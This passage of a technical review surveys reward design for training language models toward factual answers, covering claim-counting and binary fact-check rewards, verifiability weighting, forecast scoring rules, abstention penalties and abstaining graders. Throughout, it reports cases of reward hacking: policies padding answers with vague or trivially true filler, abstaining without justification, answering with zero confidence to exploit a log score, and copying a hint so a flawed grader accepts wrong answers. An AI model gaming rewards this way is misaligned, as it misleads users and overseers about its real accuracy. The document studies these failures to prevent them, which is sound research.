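| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | Almost none | Too few claims |

After FactGRPO training, filler made up a larger share of the supported claims on general questions but not on biographies. The 36% is at the bottom of the range for the trained policies that answered at length (36–46%). The reward clearly favors filler, but these figures are weak evidence that training produced much of it. Amatya and colleagues ran only about a tenth of the original number of training steps, and the reward barely rose. Their relevance judge was also unreliable when it removed a claim, agreeing with two human annotators in only 55% of those cases.

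Two other rewards, KnowRL and FAITH, were designed for short questions with known answers and failed in other ways on biographies. KnowRL's policy wrote more claims and got fewer of them right. FAITH's policy answered in about three words, which gave it the highest precision but made it nearly useless. Amatya and colleagues argue that FAITH's reward favors brevity, but the answers had already shrunk from 274 words to 3 before reinforcement learning began, when the policy learned to imitate short examples.

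FAITH's precision also depends heavily on how answers with nothing to check are scored. On general questions, it was 10.1% when such answers counted as zero and 78.1% when Amatya and colleagues left them out.

None of the five methods clearly improved on the untrained model. FactGRPO made a small but significant gain on biographies, in a score that combines precision with the number of relevant facts. The only other significant gain was in FAITH's precision, which is misleading.

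### One contradiction and the reward is zero

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward. Instead of counting claims, a verifier compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives a reward of 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none.

Filler cannot raise this reward. If an answer contains one detected error, adding ten true claims leaves the reward at 0, whereas a reward for precision would rise. Every risky claim lowers the expected reward. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of passing, an answer with one claim earns 0.9 on average and an answer with ten earns 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Vague remarks and obscure facts still do not lower the reward, because the documents do not contradict them.

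The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. VeriScore is a version of the claim-by-claim pipeline. The error rate is the average share of unsupported claims on two sets of long answers. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares general answers with another model's.

| Reward | Error rate | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| LLM judge rating overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0% |
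| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Binary | 37.5% | 53.9% |

Both fact-checked rewards reduced errors, but only the binary one did so without making the answers less appealing to the AlpacaEval judge. In examples Chen and colleagues examined, the policy trained with VeriScore added irrelevant facts and trivially true general statements. They also tried rewarding the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, and the policy's answers again became less relevant. The binary reward's advantage therefore seems to come from judging the answer as a whole, not only from looking for contradictions.

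On biographies, the binary reward cut the number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy mostly stopped making claims that the evidence did not support. These counts include only checkable claims, so they don't show whether vague sentences replaced the dropped claims, although answers on AlpacaEval became shorter overall.

The penalty for drifting from the original model, not the binary reward, encourages informative answers. When Chen and colleagues weakened this penalty, the policy wrote short, empty answers. The policies that Pham and colleagues trained to answer from supplied passages had a similar incentive to copy.

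### Errors that readers miss in image descriptions

Pang and colleagues use verifiability weighting for a different purpose. Their grader has the right answers during training, and they want to reduce elusive errors, which people looking at the picture tend to miss.

To find these errors, 65 volunteers judged statements about images. Five people judged each statement, with a limit of 20 seconds. An error counts as obvious if at least four of the five recognized it, and as elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the median response took longer than 12 seconds. For a picture of a boy and a goose, everyone rejected a claim about a toy gun that was not there, but only 40% noticed that a "blue candy" was a pacifier.

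The grader gives every right answer a reward of 1. A wrong answer earns

reward = −k × (1 − a)

where a is the share of people who judged the statement correctly. With k = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 0.1 if 80% of people would catch the error and 0.4 if only 20% would. The training algorithm raises k when the weighted errors exceed a set budget and lowers it when they fall below.

The table shows the results for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. The last column comes from a separate test in which ten people judged 100 false sentences from each version of the model.

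| Training | Accuracy, obvious | Accuracy, elusive | False sentences people detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 32.7% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy only | 80.6% | 56.8% | 60.0% |
| Weighted by verifiability | 82.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% |

Training for accuracy alone made elusive errors less frequent. But obvious errors fell faster, so elusive ones made up a larger share of those that remained. If the test questions had the same mix as the full dataset, with 1,114 obvious and 715 elusive items, the elusive share of wrong answers rose from about 48% to 59%. With the weighted reward it was about 55%, and there were fewer errors of both kinds.

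Compared with training for accuracy alone, weighting raised accuracy on elusive items by 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points across three models, and overall accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 points. Removing only the penalty undid the gain on elusive items. The drawbacks were small. On the two Qwen models, a version with a fixed k had slightly higher overall accuracy, by 0.9 and 0.5 points. On one outside test, the larger Qwen model mentioned nonexistent objects slightly more often after weighting than after accuracy-only training (31.0% against 30.4%).

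In the test with people, the prompt instructed the models to describe images "boldly" and to make specific inferences instead of writing "unclear". The test therefore shows only that the errors became easier to notice when the model had to be specific. A model free to choose its wording might respond to the same penalty by writing "a boat" instead of "a wooden boat", but Pang and colleagues did not test this.

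### Forecasts that time can settle

Graders cannot check a forecast that a central bank will cut interest rates in March until the month is over. Rewarding forecasts after the event makes such claims checkable without restricting the policy to claims that a search can verify now. However, the policy may learn to play safe by giving every event its average probability. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage this in some set-ups.

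A common measure of forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better. *Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a standard way to split it:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The calculation first groups forecasts by their stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate (the overall frequency), so higher is better. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which the forecaster cannot change.

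Suppose five of ten events happen, so the uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A safe forecaster gives every event 50%. A sharp forecaster gives 80% to five events, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. An overconfident forecaster divides the events the same way but gives the two groups 100% and 0%.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
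| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Sharp | 0 | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.20 |

The safe forecaster is perfectly calibrated and still has the worst score. A drift toward safe vagueness would appear as falling resolution.

M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, measured this with claims about small computer programs. Each claim gave a probability that a program would produce the right output for at least two of eight inputs, and running the program showed whether it did. Over twelve rounds of refitting on these outcomes, the forecasts became sharper rather than vaguer, with resolution rising from 0.051 to 0.101, and reliability improved from 0.0064 to 0.0039. In a larger replication, resolution rose by 70%.

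The forecaster in this test was a simple statistical model, not a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and it could not choose what to forecast. M and Karmakar acknowledge that an agent that can choose its claims might still choose easy ones.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from training a large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, on about 7,000 questions about news events. With the Brier score as the reward, the model's score on new questions improved from 0.186 to 0.165. Since 28.5% of the events happened, always forecasting 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The model also became more likely to rank a random event that happened above one that did not, with the probability rising from 72.5% to 75.1%. A constant forecast would give 50%. This percentage also rose with each of the four other scoring rules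 they tried.

The incentive to play safe is stronger when the model must also supply the answer, such as the name of the next prime minister. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) use a score of 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score is 2pq − q², which peaks at p² when q = p. A name with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores at most 0.0025 on average, hardly more than the 0 that any answer scores at zero confidence. Training on this score alone made the model explore less on hard questions, so they added a separate reward of 1 for a right answer, which raises the expected reward for the 5% guess to 0.0525.

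The choice of scoring rule can strengthen the incentive to avoid giving a real answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) compared the Brier score with a logarithmic score, each combined with a reward for correct answers. In a toy task, the policy trained with the Brier score gave an answer with 25% confidence. The policy trained with the logarithmic score answered "−1" with zero confidence, and its explanation was that it had no data for a prediction.

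An honest answer with a 25% chance of being correct earns, on average, 0.25² = 0.06 under the Brier version, but 0.25 + 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.31 under the logarithmic one. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0 under both, so the logarithmic version scores it above the honest answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends a score that limits the size of the penalty. The loophole does not always matter, since the policy did not collapse in this way on HotpotQA, a set of ordinary factual questions.

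### The cost to true claims that are hard to check

The main objection to rewarding checkability is that it suppresses true and useful claims that are hard to confirm. M and Karmakar raise a version of this objection, warning that checkable formats may exclude valid intuitions.

Liu and Wang's reward, which adds 1 for each claim the search supports and subtracts 0.6 for every claim made, can teach a policy to include a less probable claim and leave out a more probable one. Suppose the policy assigns a 95% probability to the claim that Lind wrote to the village teacher, but the search finds evidence for only half of all true claims this obscure. Including the claim earns 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.125 on average. If the policy assigns only a 70% probability to the claim that she studied in Uppsala, but the search always finds evidence for true claims about universities, including that claim earns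 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 on average.

Fact-checkers reject many good claims. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims and compared their verdicts with VeriScore's. Where the two people agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Verdicts also depend on the source of evidence. When they checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points, and the article supported only two fifths of the claims the web search had supported.

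One could instead lower the reward only for contradictions, as Chen and colleagues do. The fact about the teacher then wouldn't lower the reward, but an equally obscure invented fact wouldn't either.

Pang and colleagues' reward works better where it applies, because a true claim earns 1 however hard it is for people to check, but it makes the policy more cautious about uncertain claims that are hard to check. If staying silent earned 0, a claim with a penalty of 0.1 would be worth making at any confidence above about 9% (0.1/1.1), and one with a penalty of 0.4 at any confidence above about 29% (0.4/1.4). This caution is sensible because readers are less likely to catch errors in such claims. However, the method needs a grader with access to the correct answers during training, and there may be no such grader for the most useful hard-to-check claims.

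Developers can also check a few claims thoroughly instead of checking all of them less carefully. M and Karmakar tested how to choose those claims. In their small programming task, running 150 programs that the verifier had rated highly improved the verifier slightly more than running 1,500 random ones. The advantage disappeared on real code, where the verifier was so weak that the programs it rated highly were no more informative than a random sample.

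## Letting the model or the grader say it cannot tell

Some claims will stay unchecked however a developer allocates its checking budget. Training can let the policy answer "I don't know", the grader return "cannot tell", or both. Suppose a policy writes that the invented botanist Marta Lind exchanged letters with a village teacher. If the claim is a guess, the policy should have abstained, even if the grader has the letters. If the policy has reliable information about the letters but the grader has no access to the archive, the grader should abstain.

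### The penalty that makes guessing unprofitable

The basic rule for policy abstention comes from C. K. Chow's work on character recognition. A machine should refuse to name a character unless its most probable reading passes a confidence threshold. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) traces the rule to a 1957 paper by Chow, who analyzed the trade-off between errors and refusals in a 1970 paper.

For a language model, let a right answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer earn −λ. An answer that is right with probability p then earns p − (1 − p) × λ on average, which is above 0 only if p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). A developer who wants answers only above a confidence of t can set this threshold equal to t and solve for the penalty:

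λ = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A policy that is 80% confident has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 if it answers, and one that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Kalai and colleagues use the same formula but give a penalty of 2 here, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The pr/b threshold for bluffing follows from the same comparison.

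Most tests set the penalty for a wrong answer to 0, so a guess can never score below "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model as a judge, and its scale may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the rest, and the other guesses and gets 4 right. Right-or-wrong grading puts the guesser ahead by 64 to 60. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the guesser scores 64 − 36 × 3 = −44.

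This kind of grading discourages vagueness. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" for a birthday instead of "sometime in autumn". If the answer key requires a date, the vaguer reply earns no credit even if it is true. Since wrong guesses are not penalized, the incentive favors definite claims, even though the grader will refute most of them.

### Training a policy to decline

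Kalai and colleagues propose that established tests state the confidence threshold and the penalty in their instructions. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that instructions alone had little effect. They told eleven leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. On math, medical and science questions, the models typically declined less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. With a 100-point penalty, a model that is wrong 10% of the time averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 points per question, whereas declining every question would score 0.

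They then put the penalty into the training reward, a method they call reinforced hesitation. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model answered every puzzle and was wrong about 15% of the time. With penalties from 1 to 10, it declined roughly 5–15% of the easy puzzles and at least 60% of the hard ones. Of the answers it gave, 95% to more than 99% were right. With a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle.

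A penalty of 20 makes answering worthwhile only above 95% confidence. The model trained without a penalty was right 84% of the time, so its answers would score 0.84 − 0.16 × 20 = −2.36 on average. Such a policy has to learn which puzzles it can solve before it stops attempting any. The run with a penalty of 10 nearly failed. The model declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but only 10% by step 300. If it had declined everything, it would probably have kept doing so, like Bottman and Oblomkov's math models at high penalties.

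Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in the MATH dataset. The table includes some figures calculated from those they report.

| Penalty | Right | Wrong | Declined or invalid | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

The first step removes five wrong answers per hundred questions and loses only one right one. Going from 1 to 10 removes another 3.5 wrong answers but loses almost 25 right ones, about seven for each error avoided. That is worthwhile only where an error does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

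If one model could adapt to the penalty stated in its instructions, developers would not have to choose a single penalty for every use. But when Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on varying penalties, its rate of declining to answer changed by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

### When "I don't know" is the claim that pays

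A grader with an answer key can check whether an answer is right, but not whether a policy that writes "I don't know" could have answered. A fixed reward for abstaining therefore rewards a claim the grader cannot check, and training can push a policy toward abstaining in the same way it can push one toward vague remarks.

Mohamadi and colleagues tested the claim on the puzzle model trained at a penalty of 1 by repeating each declined puzzle up to 64 times. The share of puzzles it declined fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and the share it got right rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. It was therefore right on about 79% of the newly answered puzzles (15 of 19 percentage points), although a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile once the chance of being right exceeds 50%. The first "I don't know" was a poor guide to what the model could solve, though not necessarily false, because a later attempt may find a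 solution that the earlier one missed.

A developer can also require the policy to explain what information is missing. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. One unanswerable question asks for x² + y but never defines y. A small LLM judge compared the policy's explanation with a reference. Apart from one point for the correct format, the rewards were as follows.

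| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with any other explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

Without the −1 penalty for writing "I don't know" on an answerable question, the 0.3 reward for writing it with a meaningless explanation on an unanswerable one could make it score higher than an attempt. About 30% of the training questions were unanswerable. Suppose a policy cannot tell which ones they are, and would get a hard question right 10% of the time if it had an answer. Attempting the question earns 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 on average. Writing "I don't know" with a meaningless explanation would earn 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 without the penalty, but earns 0.09 − 0.7 = −0.61 with it.

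The experiments agree with this arithmetic. The table gives results on a test set that Liang, Zhai and Kang built for the purpose.

| Training | Answerable: right | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: with the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No penalty for false "I don't know" | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
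| No imitation of examples first | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

The fourth row comes closest to showing an uncheckable "I don't know" being rewarded. Without worked examples to imitate, the policy learned to decline about as many unanswerable questions as it did under the full method, but it named the missing information in only 8.5% of cases. Roughly seven in eight of its correct refusals therefore came with a wrong or irrelevant explanation, and these refusals still received a reward of 0.3.

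Teaching the policy to decline lowered its share of right answers by about ten points, compared with the 67.5% that the same training produced without unanswerable questions (last row). Liang, Zhai and Kang conclude that the gains do not come at the expense of answerable questions, but this is true only in comparison with the untrained model.

### What a "cannot tell" verdict should pay

A grader that cannot judge an output must still assign a reward or leave the output out of the update. For example, a grader might receive three comments on a program. The first is a bug report that the grader can test, and it is right 70% of the time. The second is a warning that the program will return outdated records under heavy load. Such warnings are right 90% of the time, but only a load test could confirm them. The third is that the design "feels fragile". The grader returns "cannot tell" for the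 second and third, and the table shows the comments' average rewards under four rules.

| Rule for "cannot tell" | Bug report | Warning about load | "Feels fragile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask a grader who can run load tests, and pay 0 if that grader cannot tell either | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Leave the comment out of the update | 0.7 | None | None |

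Giving an unconfirmed claim zero reward treats it like a refuted one, so the policy learns to drop the load warning, which is the most reliable of the three. With a middle value of 0.5, the policy learns to report testable bugs only when it is more than 50% confident. Below that, it gets more reward for a comment that nobody can test, whether or not the comment is true. Verifiability weighting refines this by giving different rewards for different claims.

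Only escalation to a stronger grader separates claims that are merely hard to check from claims that nothing could refute, but it also takes the most resources. A developer could escalate a random quarter of the cases, but would then have to leave the rest out of the update, because if they earned 0, the average reward for the load warning would fall to 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The drawback of leaving outputs out is that a policy that already writes many vague comments gets no direct push away from them.

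### How graders use the verdict

A grader that can abstain may be more reliable when it does decide. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier for agents that operate a computer. It abstains when its findings do not show whether the agent completed the task, or when repeated checks disagree. On phone tasks from AndroidWorld, it decided 82% of cases and was right in 95.1% of those. On desktop tasks from OSWorld, it decided 78% and was right in 88.7% of those. Counting its abstentions as failures gave false positive rates of 7.7% on AndroidWorld and 13.9% on OSWorld, about half those of a vision-language model used as a judge. But on OSWorld it then recognized only 71.3% of the successful runs, compared with 75.0% for the vision-language model. A policy trained with abstentions scored as failures would miss the reward for some of its successful runs.

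Fact-checkers often have a label for claims they cannot settle, "not enough information". *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that searches for evidence and then labels a claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". A correct "not enough information" earns 2 points regardless of the evidence cited, but a correct "supported" or "refuted" earns 2 points only if the verifier cites all the reference evidence, and 1 point if it cites more than half.

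This could make "not enough information" earn more reward than "supported" even when the verifier rates "supported" as more likely. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that a claim is supported and a 35% chance that it is unsettled. It also estimates a 40% chance of finding all the evidence and a 20% chance of finding more than half but not all of it. Leaving aside a separate reward for evidence, "supported" earns 0.6 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.6 on average, and "not enough information" earns 0.35 × 2 = 0.7.

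The published results suggest that the trained verifier did not mainly learn to use "not enough information" as an escape, since that should have made it worse at labeling the other claims. On SciFACT, a set of scientific claims, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters recognized 90.3% of the unsettled claims after training, up from 63.7%, while its label accuracy on the other claims stayed at about 50%. On three other collections, that accuracy rose. The verifier trained on claims whose correct label was known, so an unjustified "not enough information" earned no points for the label. When a grader judges new claims, there are no known labels to show which of its abstentions are unjustified.

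*Cherry-pick Override* reports that LLM judges without suitable training may say too rarely that they cannot tell. Low confidence is only one reason to withhold a verdict. If two sources contradict each other, a judge that reads only one can be confident and still have no basis for a decision. *Cherry-pick Override* therefore treats "conflicting" as a separate verdict.

It is unclear whether larger models abstain less. He and colleagues report that they do, and their results for Qwen support this. But their larger Llama model recognized slightly more unsettled claims than the smaller one on all four collections that had such claims. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), judges with 27 billion and 122 billion parameters abstained more often than a judge with 9 billion on claims that the evidence could settle.

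The same paper examined 33 "not enough information" verdicts that remained even though the relevant passage was present. In 15 cases the judge had abstained. In the other 18 it had decided, but a rule in the surrounding software had overridden it. Escalating to a stronger model might help with the first group, but the second needs a change to the rule. The judge also tended to require a passage that explicitly refuted the claim, whereas human annotators accepted a film's description as science fiction as evidence that it was not horror. If "not enough information" verdicts earned no reward, a policy would have an incentive to stay close to its source's wording, as the policies that Pham and colleagues trained did.

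### Unverifiable examples in a verifier's training data

Training on examples that nobody could have verified can also make a verifier less reliable. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) trained a verifier to check each step of an answer that combines facts from several passages. They first searched three question collections for a chain of facts leading from the passages to the official answer. They found none for about 3% to 14% of the questions, depending on the collection, and left those questions out of the verifier's 11,500 training examples. They then trained a second verifier on the same 11,500 examples plus 5,300 that had no such chain.

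Five language models answered questions with the help of each verifier. With the second verifier, their accuracy was lower on every collection, by 0.3 to 5.7 percentage points and 2.6 on average. Kwon and colleagues explain that the additional examples taught the verifier to approve steps the passages did not support. The figures measure the models' final answers, so they show the damage to the verifier only indirectly.

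This does not rule out giving a verifier unverifiable examples, because the harmful ones had the same format as ordinary examples and were not marked as unverifiable. In another experiment, Kwon and colleagues removed a necessary passage and trained the verifier to return "missing evidence" with a search query. Retrieving three passages with that query raised average accuracy from 44.9% to 85.8%. Most of this gain presumably comes from restoring the missing passage, and the researchers did not compare the method with searching every time. The experiment still shows a useful form of escalation, in which "cannot tell" starts a search for the missing evidence.

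### Grader abstention in training

In *Audit-First VAPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested grader abstention while training a policy. Their system applies an update when the score for the verifier's verdict is high. If the score is in a middle range, it consults a second verifier and applies the update only if the two agree. It discards all other updates. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-0.8B on grade-school math.

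| Updates applied | Share applied | Share of those in the wrong direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Random selection | 41% | 9.6% | 69.8% |
| High scores only | 32% | 7.5% | 73.2% |
| All that a second verifier confirms | 74% | 6.7% | 73.5% |
| High scores, and middle scores that a second verifier confirms | 41% | 7.0% | 74.1% |

Discarding updates at random did not help, so the benefit came from choosing which updates to discard. Most of the benefit came from abstention alone, and the second verifier added only 0.9 points. That gain is too small to rely on, because the paper gives two accuracy figures for an earlier version of the system, 73.3% and 72.4%, which differ by the same amount. The math problems also had definite answers, so the policy had little opportunity to become vague.

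Abstention helps only when a grader recognizes that it cannot judge an answer. Moya and colleagues study graders that can only accept or reject, and so never report that they cannot tell. They prove that no method based only on these verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the loss of correct answers, because the verdicts do not show which accepted answers are wrong.

Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers against ground truth. The audits show which changes to the model would make the known errors rarer. The method then removes the part of each change that would alter the overall acceptance rate. If the grader accepts every correct answer, any reduction in accepted errors means an equal increase in correct answers.

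They tested the method on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong. After ordinary training with GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%. Copying the hint is a single, uniform error, so a few audits reveal most of the problem. Vague comments vary more, and even an auditor would be unable to judge many of them.

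Other forms of escalation gave weaker results in studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed. TinyV uses a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejects, which improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points. It recovers wrongly rejected answers but would not catch a vague remark that the first checker had accepted. Another study alternated between a flawed checker and a perfect one during training. Using the perfect checker every second step prevented the worst collapses, but using it every tenth step did not. Even with the perfect checker every second step, the policy kept producing the text that triggered the flaw. Moya and colleagues may have needed fewer true labels because their method directly counteracts the errors that the audits find.

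Developers have trained policies with discarded updates, second verifiers and audits, mostly on small models and tasks with definite answers. They have also trained with fact-checkers that treat unconfirmed claims as unsupported, which amounts to giving them a reward of 0. None of these experiments used an intermediate reward for "cannot tell", and Gupta and Joshi list no abstaining grader among the ten families of remedies they found. So only arithmetic supports the prediction that such a reward would stop a policy from drifting toward vague remarks.
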